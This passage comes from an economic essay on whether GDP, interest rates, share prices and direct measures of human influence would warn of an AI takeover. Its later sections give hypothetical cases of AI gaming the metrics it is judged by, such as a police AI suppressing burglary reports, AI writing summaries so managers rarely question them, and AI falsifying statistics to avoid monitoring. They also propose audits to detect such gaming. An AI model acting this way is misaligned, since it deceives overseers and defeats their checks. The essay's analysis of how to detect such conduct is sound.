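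Productivity rose by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the same revised release. This is no faster than the average since 2022. AI improved greatly during that year and many more people used it, so if it were the main cause of faster productivity growth, we would expect growth to have picked up further. The skeptics have the better case for now, although a small effect from AI could be hidden in these figures.

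### How much growth the accounts are missing

BEA's barter estimate gives 0.22 percentage points a year for all free content, including AI. Counting in-house data as investment adds another 0.07.

Korinek and McKelvey's figures make it possible to estimate the missing improvement in model development. Computing for this purpose averaged about a quarter of one percent of American GDP over 2024 and 2025. If better algorithms make each dollar of it three times as productive every year, and the accounts miss the whole improvement, they understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points. (This multiplies the share of GDP by the natural logarithm of three, which is 1.1.)

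The accounts may also miss some growth from paid subscriptions. If households bought a fifth of the AI services in Korinek and McKelvey's estimate, and the official price index missed the entire 94 percent fall in price, the accounts would understate growth by about another 0.2 percentage points.

Together these come to about 0.8 percentage points a year. This probably overstates what the accounts miss about AI, because most free content and in-house data have nothing to do with AI, and better test scores may be worth little to users. But the total leaves out companies' unrecorded spending on reorganizing their work, which the J-curve describes, and some improvements that AI helped make in other products. Still, it is far below Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound of 4 points.

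An error of this size could make growth of nearly 3 percent look like 2 percent, but it could not hide growth of 9 percent or more, which Kokotajlo would count as a clear acceleration. Recording problems seem to explain only a small part of the present gap between what AI can do and its measured effect on GDP. Most of the gap exists because companies have not yet used AI to produce many more of the goods and services that people buy.

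The error could grow with the industry. If spending on computing for model development reached 3 percent of GDP and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the same calculation would give more than 3 percentage points of missing growth a year. By then, however, the United States would be spending about $1 trillion a year on developing AI models, which would be hard to overlook.

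## Whether real GDP growth tracks technological change

Real GDP growth might not be a reliable guide to technological change. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that it could stay moderate during a technological explosion even if statisticians recorded every transaction correctly.

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of different goods and services, weighted by their shares of spending, and new technology changes those shares. If people spend a shrinking share of their money on whatever is improving fastest, rapid progress may have little effect on the average.

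### When real growth measures well-being

Real growth consistently measures how much better off people are only if tastes are common and homothetic, meaning that everyone has the same tastes and budget shares do not change with income. A household with ten times another's income would then buy ten times as much of everything, though both might change their budget shares if prices changed.

A household that spends 80 percent of its budget on bread would pay about 0.8 percent of its budget for 1 percent more bread. If all households have the same budget shares, the weighted average is the share of their total budget they would pay for the year's extra goods. Economists can then combine growth from different years without the result depending on which good improved first.

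People's actual tastes do not meet this condition. As Trammell points out, Elon Musk spends a much smaller share of his budget on basic food than someone who is starving. Countries also spend a smaller share on basic food as they grow richer.

Critics of GDP more often complain that it leaves out home cooking, free software and better health. Trammell thinks statisticians could in principle correct these omissions, for example by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free product. But the corrected figure would still be a weighted average, so the problem with tastes would remain.

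### Food and string quartets

In Trammell's main example, an economy at first produces only food, and both food output and real GDP grow by 5 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet. Once performances are common, their number grows by 1 percent a year. People can enjoy only so much food in a day, so the more they have, the less they will pay for a little extra. Spending shifts to music, and GDP growth falls toward 1 percent. Yet everyone is better off than they would have been without the invention, because they have just as much food and can also hear music.

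The table adds illustrative numbers, starting in a year when people spend equally on food and quartets. The assumed elasticity of substitution between them is one half.

| Year | Food | Quartets | Food's share of spending | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 3.0% |
| 25 | 339 | 128 | 27% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 1,147 | 164 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 270 | 2% | 1.1% |

Economists have long known about slowdowns of this kind. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) presents the example as a case of Baumol's cost disease, in which spending drifts toward services whose productivity grows slowly. More surprisingly, real GDP would grow faster if the quartet were never invented. Over the century in the table, real GDP grows a little more than fivefold. With food alone it would grow about 130-fold, although people would eat exactly the same amount and have no music.

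Real GDP also depends on the route an economy takes, so two economies can produce identical goods and have very different real GDP. Economists call this path dependence. Suppose all the musicians stop playing in year 100. People now have only food, the same as in the economy that never had quartets. But their real GDP falls even further below that economy's, because they have just lost something that took 98 percent of their spending.

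The example works only because the new good grows slowly, and many new goods grow quickly. Trammell acknowledges that semiconductors, for instance, have improved much faster than musical performances. He gives two reasons why new goods might still slow average growth. First, if a fixed number of researchers can improve one product by 5 percent a year, they might improve each of five products by only 1 percent. Second, companies learn by producing, so they may improve a new product slowly while they make few units of it.

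### When every good becomes unlimited

Copies of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* were once scarce, but today anyone can open as many as they like in a web browser for free. People now spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. If they wanted only old stories, their consumption of books could already have grown enormously. In Trammell's model, every good starts out scarce and later becomes abundant, and spending moves to newer goods that are still scarce.

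Each good starts out too expensive for anyone to buy. As it becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, until it is free and they can have an unlimited amount. By then they spend nothing on it and spend their money on newer goods instead. Newer goods are always passing through the earlier stages, so the overall pattern of spending never changes. Measured growth therefore stays constant, even though the quantity of every good eventually grows without limit.

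For example, if each good takes 200 years to go from its first sale to being free, GDP grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows one good over its life.

| Years until the good is free | Yearly growth in its quantity | Spending on it (halfway = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 5.3% | 27 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 100 |
| 20 | 2.2% | 66 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 13 |

Two years before the good becomes free, its quantity is growing by almost 11 percent a year, but people spend so little on it that it adds no more to GDP growth than it did a century earlier. Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

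In the model, production of each good can explode without raising GDP growth, but a speed-up across all goods would raise it. If every good became free in 20 years instead of 200, GDP would grow by about 20 percent a year. For AI to transform this economy without raising growth, it would have to change what people produce as well as how fast they produce it.

Steady GDP growth can also exaggerate technological progress. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2024) models an economy in which inventors introduce the same number of new goods every year. Measured GDP in this economy can keep growing at a positive rate even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not grow exponentially.

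### Goods that lose weight as they become cheap

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth makes a related argument about prices in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). He notes that American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, while the price of a transistor has fallen, by his rough guess, at least a trillionfold.

In one example, an economy produces three units of apples and three of brass, at $1 per unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and brass production rises to 15 units. Measured real GDP growth depends heavily on whether statisticians use prices from before or after the change.

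| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technique | $6.00 | $18.00 | 200% |
| After the new technique | $3.30 | $4.50 | 36% |

When real GDP is calculated at the later prices, brass has little weight because it has become so cheap. Wentworth concludes that real GDP mainly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. He expects real GDP growth to look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because something would remain expensive and dominate the measure, even if it were only paintings by the old masters.

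The official American figures use a somewhat different method. Since 1996, the Bureau of Economic Analysis has compared each period with the one before it, using the prices of both, and linked the results in a chain. In the apples and brass example, this method gives growth of 102 percent, which would be obvious in the statistics. Wentworth acknowledges the difference and says that under this method, dramatic progress in one industry raises growth for a few years, until that industry's prices have fallen far enough.

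Those few years could provide an important warning. If food production in the quartet economy suddenly starts growing by 50 percent a year instead of 5, when people spend equally on both goods, GDP growth jumps from 3 percent to about 25 percent. It then falls to 7 percent after five years and 2 percent after ten, as food loses its share of spending. But if food made up only 5 percent of spending at the start, growth would rise from 1.2 percent to only about 3.5 percent and fall below 2 percent within three years. A revolution would therefore be obvious for a while if it came in something people already spend heavily on, but one in a minor product might look like an ordinary good year.

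In the online discussion of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, a critic argued that GDP is right to give cheap goods little weight. The critic's example was wine made in 2058, which nobody can produce today and which will be cheap in 2058, though nobody would call that a technological revolution. The critic also pointed out that with suitable tastes, real GDP would measure well-being perfectly no matter how far any price fell. This would be true if people always spent the same share of their income on each good. A tenfold increase in the output of a good that takes 10 percent of spending would then raise GDP by 26 percent.

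Wentworth replied that he was not treating GDP as a measure of value. He claimed that people cannot tell from the GDP curve whether a technological revolution has happened, at least when a good's price falls by more than its consumption rises. Much of the dispute is therefore a factual question about how people respond to lower prices. Computers give his claim some support, since their share of American income has fallen since 2000 despite rapid growth in computing power.

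Another reader imagined a pill that adds 30 healthy years to people's lives. It would add a great deal to GDP if it started out expensive and slowly became cheaper, but little if it were nearly free from the first day. In the second case, the collapse of existing health care might even make GDP fall. The reader concluded that GDP growth "has slow takeoff built in as an assumption". This is a weakness in using GDP growth as a warning sign, because the most abrupt advances could be the hardest to see in the figures.

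### Why fast growth is still likely after full automation

In Trammell's central case for full automation, the economy grows a million to ten million times as fast as it does today, because growth would then depend on how quickly machines could multiply. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason robots would have to be slower. He also argues that machines working 100 times as fast as people could make a thousand years of progress in ten.

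He is very uncertain about this, however. He puts the chance at about one in three that something in fixed supply permanently limits growth before it has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, historical artifacts and the human touch. If nothing does, he still sees a one-in-four chance that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate, for example because people keep shifting their spending to new, slower-growing goods. The total chance of such a peak is

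1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

Trammell's even odds concern growth of ten times today's rate, or 20 or 30 percent a year, which is well above Kokotajlo's threshold for a clear acceleration. Growth could fall in the lower half of Trammell's range and still exceed that threshold. He gives no probability that it will stay near 2 or 3 percent. His odds also concern the eventual peak, and he finds it plausible that slow adoption and regulation would hold growth back for two or three decades. Full automation might therefore raise growth enormously, but too late for GDP statistics to serve as a warning of a takeover.

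Critics say that results like the quartet example come from the tastes Trammell assumes, not from anything about AI. In his models, people soon have enough of any one good and always want new ones. The critics argue that earlier technologies brought new goods too, and that it would be a coincidence if AI arrived just as people turned to slower-growing ones. Trammell replies that machines able to do any work could change the direction of the economy as well as its speed, because they would invent goods that people would not otherwise have. This makes moderate growth possible under full automation, but not especially likely, since the new goods could also grow faster than average.

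### Where GDP is still a good guide

Real GDP works well for many comparisons. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into a single measure of well-being. They found that it is highly correlated with GDP per person across countries, with important exceptions. Western Europe, for example, is considerably closer to the United States in living standards than in GDP per person.

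Trammell objects to using GDP to compare possible futures. He thinks someone who learned how fast GDP would grow over the next 20 years would learn surprisingly little about how prosperous people would become. He accepts that GDP is a good guide when comparing countries at a given time, and that within one country, years, decades and centuries with higher GDP are usually better than nearby ones with lower GDP.

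In his most extreme example, the first good grows by 5 percent a year, the next by 2.5 percent, the next by 1.67 percent and so on. GDP eventually grows by 0.5 percent a year in a world that invents ten goods, but by 2.5 percent in a poorer world that stops after two. Yet in both worlds, countries with higher GDP are richer and recessions are bad years, so economists would not detect the problem from these everyday comparisons.

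People who expect an economic warning reason that growth would be much faster if AI were about to transform the world than if it were not. Past correlations between GDP and living standards do not support this reasoning, because it compares two possible futures and the correlations come from a single history.

The size of the gap in practice is hard to establish. Trammell and Jones estimate well-being from what people will give up to reduce their risk of dying, and find that it may have risen more than fivefold in the United States since 1940, while conventional calculations based on consumption suggest that it roughly doubled. But their method gives a fall of more than half under a different assumption about interest rates, so the estimate is weak evidence.

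### When AI systems do the spending

The weights in real GDP reflect the wants of those with money to spend, who are now almost all people. If AI systems came to direct much of the spending, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the weights would increasingly reflect those systems' purchases. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, argues that the goods machines need become cheaper faster than the goods people need. The same economy would then show faster growth if goods were weighted by machines' purchases rather than people's.

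Suppose purchases of computing equipment grow by 20 percent a year and all other purchases by 2 percent, whether people or AI systems make them. People spend 5 percent of their money on computing equipment, and AI systems spend 80 percent of theirs. The table compares three economies that differ only in who directs the spending.

| Share of spending that people direct | GDP growth | Growth in what people buy |
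|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 9.7% | 2.9% |
| 25% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

Purchases of each kind of good grow at the same rate in all three economies, and people's own purchases grow no faster in the third than in the first. Yet an economist who compared those two might conclude that technology was advancing much faster in the third. The effect could also go the other way. If AI systems bought only power plants, and the number built grew by 1 percent a year, GDP growth would be 2.8 percent in the first economy and about 2 percent in the second.

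AI systems also need electricity and maintenance, which GDP usually leaves out as intermediate inputs. Partly for this reason, one of Korinek's central scenarios in *Comments on GWP Growth* is that AI takes off while GDP, measured from a human point of view, more or less stagnates.

As in his work with McKelvey, he imagines the AIs on their own island. People sell oil to the AIs and buy services from them. These services improve enormously every year but make up only a small part of what people consume. "Human GDP" rises modestly, while "AI GDP" almost doubles each year. If the AIs drive up the price of energy, human GDP might even fall.

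Korinek and McKelvey think the two measures could eventually converge if people benefit widely from AI, or remain far apart if they do not. A gap would not by itself show that people had lost control, because they might own the AI island and choose to reinvest its income.

Trammell's mechanism for moderate growth also depends on who spends the money. People lose interest in goods they already have plenty of, but an AI system that aimed to acquire more computers might never have enough. If such systems controlled most of the money, they would keep spending on fast-growing goods, and measured growth would probably be very high. New goods are therefore most likely to keep measured growth moderate while people still do most of the spending. During that time, an AI system could gain control of a government or an army without changing what anyone buys.

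## Whether other indicators would show a loss of control sooner

If an AI system could take control without changing what people buy, they would need some other warning. A good indicator would change early, reflect who is in control rather than how much work machines do, and rarely give false alarms. Researchers have proposed using broader sets of economic statistics, market prices, and direct measures of human influence.

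### Nordhaus's tests and the Transformation Tracker

The economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an "economic singularity", a time when advances in computing push economic growth above 20 percent a year. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017; journal version 2021) applied them to American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab later based its Transformation Tracker partly on three of the six.

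| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | In Stanford's tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous | No, hard to measure regularly |
| Productivity growth accelerates | Negative | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Yes |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative | No, could move either way |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Positive | Yes |
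| Productivity rises outside the computer industry because statisticians miss improvements in computers | Negative | No, lacks regular data |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. Capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, so he calculated that it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. He expected the change to "flash warning signals" long before workers' share of income disappeared.

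But a straight-line projection is a poor guide to timing if the trend accelerates. If capital's share is 40 percent and rises by 0.47 points a year, it takes 85 years to reach 80 percent. If AI raised the pace to 5 points a year, it would take eight years. The test is also prone to false alarms, because capital's share rises whenever companies gain enough market power to charge higher prices, even if they automate nothing.

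The Stanford tracker follows twelve indicators. To decide whether one is unusual, the researchers measure how much it varied before 2020, usually from 1997 through 2019, and how long unusual values tended to last. They then simulate many versions of the years since 2019 in which the indicator keeps fluctuating in the same way. If its actual average over the past year is higher than 95 percent of the simulated values, they call it strong evidence of an AI-driven transformation. They call a result between the 80th and 95th percentiles mild evidence, one in the bottom fifth contradictory evidence, and anything else neutral.

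These are the readings for July 1, 2026, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild (4) | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Output growth; total factor productivity; labor productivity; energy use; two measures of automation along supply chains |

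The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". If the twelve indicators had only fluctuated around a constant level, we would expect two or three to show at least mild evidence by chance. Six did, but three of those overlap because they concern computers or software.

The researchers also center their simulations on each indicator's 2010 trend level instead of extending the trend. An indicator that keeps rising as it did before modern AI can therefore count as strong evidence, and both strong indicators are continuing old upward trends. This choice is reasonable for tracking a long transformation, but it makes the readings weaker evidence that AI has recently changed anything.

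The supply-chain measures are the most relevant to a takeover. They give the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital, counting every supplier. In the three-firm economy, households pay $800 for bread, of which $200 becomes the bakery's profit and $100 the farm's, so the share is 37.5 percent. If the bakery replaces all its bakers with machines, its profit rises to $500 and the share to 75 percent. The rest still goes to farm workers, because the automated bakery needs them to produce its wheat.

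A share of 100 percent would mean that nobody in the supply chain was doing paid work. An AI system that wanted to survive without people would need a share close to that in electronics, energy and machinery. In July 2026 the share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, so the tracker shows no sign that AI could soon do without human workers. That is some reassurance about an open attack on people, but not about an AI that stays in power by keeping people at work.

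None of the twelve indicators measures who makes decisions. The lab chose measures of actual economic impact over more speculative leading indicators, so most of the twelve will move late.

### How long faster growth takes to stand out

The tracker's method can also show how long it would take to tell faster growth from an ordinary good year. Suppose annual growth averages 2 percent with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, and each year is independent of the last. Growth above about 4.5 percent in a year would then be strong evidence that growth had sped up.

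Averaging several years makes ordinary variation less important. The number of years needed for an 80 percent chance of crossing the 95 percent threshold is roughly

years = (2.5 × normal variation / increase in growth)²

If average growth rises from 2 to 3 percent, this gives (2.5 × 1.5 / 1)², or about 14 years.

| New average growth | Chance that the first full year is strong evidence | Years of data for an 80% chance of detection |
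|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16% | 14 |
| 4% | 38% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 64% | 1.5 |
| 9% | Over 99% | 0.3 |

Even if growth never accelerated, one year in twenty would count as strong evidence that it had, so over 14 years there would be about an even chance of at least one false alarm. In real economies, good years also tend to follow good years, which makes a lasting change harder to recognize.

This delay comes on top of the publication lag in the formula for warning time. It hardly matters for growth of 9 percent, which would stand out within about two quarters. But anyone trying to detect the acceleration at 3 percent, while there was still plenty of time to act, might wait more than a decade for good evidence.

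### Interest rates

Market prices could move much earlier, because investors trade on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save today, so fewer are willing to lend and borrowers have to offer higher rates.

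In its simplest form, the relationship is

r = ρ + δ + g / σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the growth of consumption per person. The last term, σ, measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another.

Suppose impatience is 1 percent and σ is 1. With growth of 1 percent and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 2 percent. If growth rose to 30 percent, the rate would be 31 percent. If growth stayed at 1 percent but investors saw a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, or about 10 percent over a decade, the rate would be 3 percent.

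A ten-year bond reflects expectations for the next ten years, so in principle it could give years of warning. The US government also sells bonds that compensate investors for inflation, so real rates are easy to observe every trading day. Using such bonds and forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues find that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth.

Real rates rose substantially in 2026. Ten-year inflation-protected bonds yielded 1.84 percent at an auction in November 2025 (Enna, 2025, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*). On November 16, 2026, the ten-year real yield was 2.92 percent (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*).

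In the formula, a rise of 1.1 points would result if investors came to fear a yearly extinction risk of about 1 percent, or if they expected growth to be a point faster. But people who follow the bond market gave more ordinary explanations. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes most of the year's increase to an inflation shock. Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher* (2026) cites inflation data and comments from the Federal Reserve for a rise of almost 0.3 points in the ten-year real yield over ten days in mid-November. We cannot tell from an interest rate which of these explanations is right.

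Interest rates would also rise little until investors were fairly confident that explosive growth was coming. If investors saw a 10 percent chance that growth would jump from 1 to 30 percent in five years, the ten-year rate would rise only from 2 to about 2.8 percent under the same assumptions. Investors value bonds most in futures where they remain relatively poor, so a 10 percent chance of great wealth has little effect on bond prices. A 50 percent chance of the jump would raise the rate to about 6.6 percent, an obvious increase. Rates were around 3 percent in late 2026, which suggests that investors thought explosive growth within five years was much less likely than that.

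Investors may be mistaken. In their original online essay, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Outside investors can't test companies' unreleased models, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic never became public. Someone who expects a catastrophe that kills everyone can borrow money and spend it beforehand, but has few other ways to profit from being right, because they wouldn't be alive to collect.

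### A takeover that people survive

Chow and colleagues define unaligned AI as AI that causes human extinction. Most scenarios in which people gradually lose control do not begin with extinction, and this difference can reverse the effect on interest rates.

Someone who fears becoming poor wants to save more, which pushes interest rates down. The table applies the same assumptions to several expectations. In the survivable takeover, people's consumption falls by half but their bonds still pay.

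| What investors expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 1% growth and no special risk | 2% |
| The same, plus a 1% yearly risk of extinction | 3% |
| The same, plus a 1% yearly risk of a survivable takeover | 1% |
| The same, plus both risks | 2% |
| 5% growth with people in control | 6% |
| 5% growth with people losing control | 6% |

Investors could thus fear both extinction and a survivable takeover while the interest rate did not change. If people grew richer as they lost influence, as in relative disempowerment, the rate would rise just as it would in a boom that people controlled. Doubts about whether an AI-run government would honor its bonds would raise yields further.

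Economists disagree about how an economic singularity would affect interest rates. Nordhaus expected capital to become so plentiful that its return and real interest rates would fall to zero. The Stanford researchers expect each unit of capital to produce more, which would raise rates. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that if people always want the new goods that growth brings, as in Trammell's models, they may be just as keen to save as before. Expected growth would then leave rates unchanged, although expected extinction would still raise them.

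The most direct evidence so far goes against the simple prediction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which a forecasting website's expected date for human-level AI moved earlier.

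In a standard model, this would mean that the average release made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or made them less worried about extinction or less hopeful of unlimited abundance. Andrews and Farboodi also suggest that AI's gains may go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is correct.

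The study is fairly good evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, since the pattern remained after several checks for other news. It also shows why rates are a poor warning sign. An observer would have to know both whether AI had caused a change in rates and whether a fall was good news or bad.

### Company valuations

Kokotajlo suggested watching the market value of the leading AI projects. Share prices respond quickly, but Chow and colleagues consider them harder to interpret than interest rates. Faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction would lower share prices.

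High prices for AI shares could mean that investors expect to benefit from AI or that they fear it. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which people worry that AI will take their income, so they insure themselves by buying AI companies' shares, which would be worth more if that happened. In the model, a 1 percent chance of such an event is enough to make AI shares roughly twice as expensive, relative to their dividends, as other shares.

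These prices are noisy. On November 5, 2026, the American stock market fell 4.4 percent, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026), and an index of chip companies was down as much as 11.2 percent during the day. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributes the sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which might slow data center construction. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the new American capacity expected in 2028.

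Ehsan (2026) reports in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that chip shares lost more than 10 percent in both October and November, the first consecutive monthly losses of that size since 2008. They fell another 6.4 percent on December 4. *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (梁, 2026), a Chinese report on that day's trading, attributes the fall mainly to disappointing sales at OpenAI and also mentions that Nvidia had delayed a quarterly filing because of weak financial controls.

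In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier and Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, but someone using chip shares as an indicator would have concluded that AI was losing momentum. Investors had good reasons to sell, but these mainly concerned sales, financing, construction delays and accounting. The same chip index had another large swing in July, when it lost 12 percent in two trading days while the Dow Jones index of large American companies reached a record (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*).

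Comparing the share prices of individual companies may be more useful. On December 4, Anthropic's shares rose by more than 4 percent to a record while most AI shares fell, which suggests that investors think Anthropic is ahead. Kokotajlo thinks it matters whether several groups have comparable AI. But a share price reflects the profits that investors expect to receive. If profits kept rising, the share price probably would too, even if the company's managers could no longer overrule their own AI.

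### Direct measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. For the economy, they suggest reporting AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital. They would also track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

These measures are closer to the question of control than interest rates or productivity, but each can still mislead.

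| Measure | Why it might rise while people keep control | Why it might stay low while people lose control |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | People own the AI systems and direct what they do | A cheap AI system advises the government |
| Share of major corporate decisions made by AI | Managers check the results and can take the decisions back | Managers formally decide but always follow the AI's advice |
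| Unsupervised AI spending | The spending is routine, such as restocking shelves | People approve every payment without examining it |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest further measures for culture and politics, such as the share of widely read or watched material that AI creates and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces. They also suggest measuring the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. Because most tests of AI focus on science and mathematics, they want researchers to test how well it can persuade people emotionally or create new ideologies. Persuasion matters in most of the routes to power that Kokotajlo describes, so such tests might give an earlier warning than any measure of AI's economic role.

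By late 2026, Korinek and McKelvey had made a first attempt at measuring AI's share of the economy with their estimate of "AI GDP". Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads is closer to measuring delegation. That share rose steeply during 2026, which shows how quickly delegation can spread, but the figure covers only one company, and people still supervised the work.

To interpret any of these figures, we would need to know what level is dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question, along with how to distinguish AI that helps people make decisions from AI that displaces them. Companies already let software trade shares and manage deliveries, so some spending is already unsupervised, and an alarm triggered by every increase would go off constantly.

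Testing whether people can still overrule AI would be more informative than counting how often they use it. Suppose a company's managers approve 990 of 1,000 AI recommendations. They may do so because the recommendations are good, or because they have stopped reading them. To find out, an auditor could secretly add 50 bad recommendations. If the managers reject 45 of these, their oversight still works, but if they reject only five, the company has effectively handed its decisions to the AI, even though managers still sign off on them.

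A test like this could reveal a problem well before profits or output changed. It would also produce fewer false alarms than a count of AI decisions, because more delegation would not by itself affect the result. But auditors can only plant mistakes they know how to recognize. If AI became much better than people at running companies, managers and auditors might be unable to tell a harmful plan from a good one. The test also wouldn't show whether managers who rejected a recommendation could make the AI comply.

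### When the measures stop being reliable

People may lose control partly because they rely on measures. In *What failure looks like* (2019), which Kulveit and colleagues quote, Christiano warns that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. AI systems would improve the figures people judge them by, while what those figures were supposed to represent got worse.

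Suppose a city uses AI to run its police department and judges the AI by the number of reported burglaries. At first there are 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 60 percent of them. The AI finds that the easiest way to lower the number of reports is to make reporting tedious.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share that victims report | 60% | 40% |
| Reported burglaries | 600 | 480 |

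Reported burglaries fall by 20 percent while actual burglaries rise by 20 percent. The AI can cause this just by trying many methods and keeping the ones that improve its score, even if nobody programmed it to deceive the city.

Measures of human influence would have the same weakness. If a law required people to approve every major corporate decision, companies might train their AI systems to get approvals quickly. The systems could learn to write summaries that managers seldom question, and official figures would still show people making 100 percent of major decisions.

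Christiano also warns that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence. Such systems might eventually dominate an institution and cause it to break down suddenly. Until then, they would have a reason to perform well on whatever people monitored, because good results would bring them more responsibility.

This complicates Christiano's earlier forecast that growth would give warning. People would learn from rapid growth that AI had become powerful, but not that anything was wrong. In his 2019 scenario, growth and most other official measures could look excellent for years.

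The city in the example could discover the problem by asking a random sample of households whether they had been burgled, because such a survey would not depend on the police department's AI. National accounts have a similar safeguard in their separate estimates of spending and income.

Using AI to help produce the statistics could weaken these checks. Companies might use the same AI model to report both their sales and their wages, and a statistical agency might use it to fill in missing answers and reconcile the results. Spending and income would then match more closely, but only because the model had made the same mistakes in both. An AI system that was deliberately hiding something could make them match even more closely, but it would need access to many companies' records or to the agency itself.

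AI checkers can also miss mistakes without intending to deceive. Chen had AI agents write most of *Hedging the Singularity* while other agents tested the results. An error in his instructions made one of the paper's three main propositions incorrect as written, and the testing agents did not notice it, although their job included finding such flaws. The error does not affect the result about share prices, but it shows that additional AI reviewers do not necessarily provide an independent check.

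Some measurements are easier to protect from falsification. Electricity use and chip shipments leave physical records that inspectors can compare with companies' reports, though these records show the scale of AI rather than who controls it. A statistical agency could also send people to examine original records at randomly chosen companies. If AI had falsified 2 percent of all reports, inspectors who checked 200 at random would have a 98 percent chance of getting at least one false report, but they would still have to recognize it.
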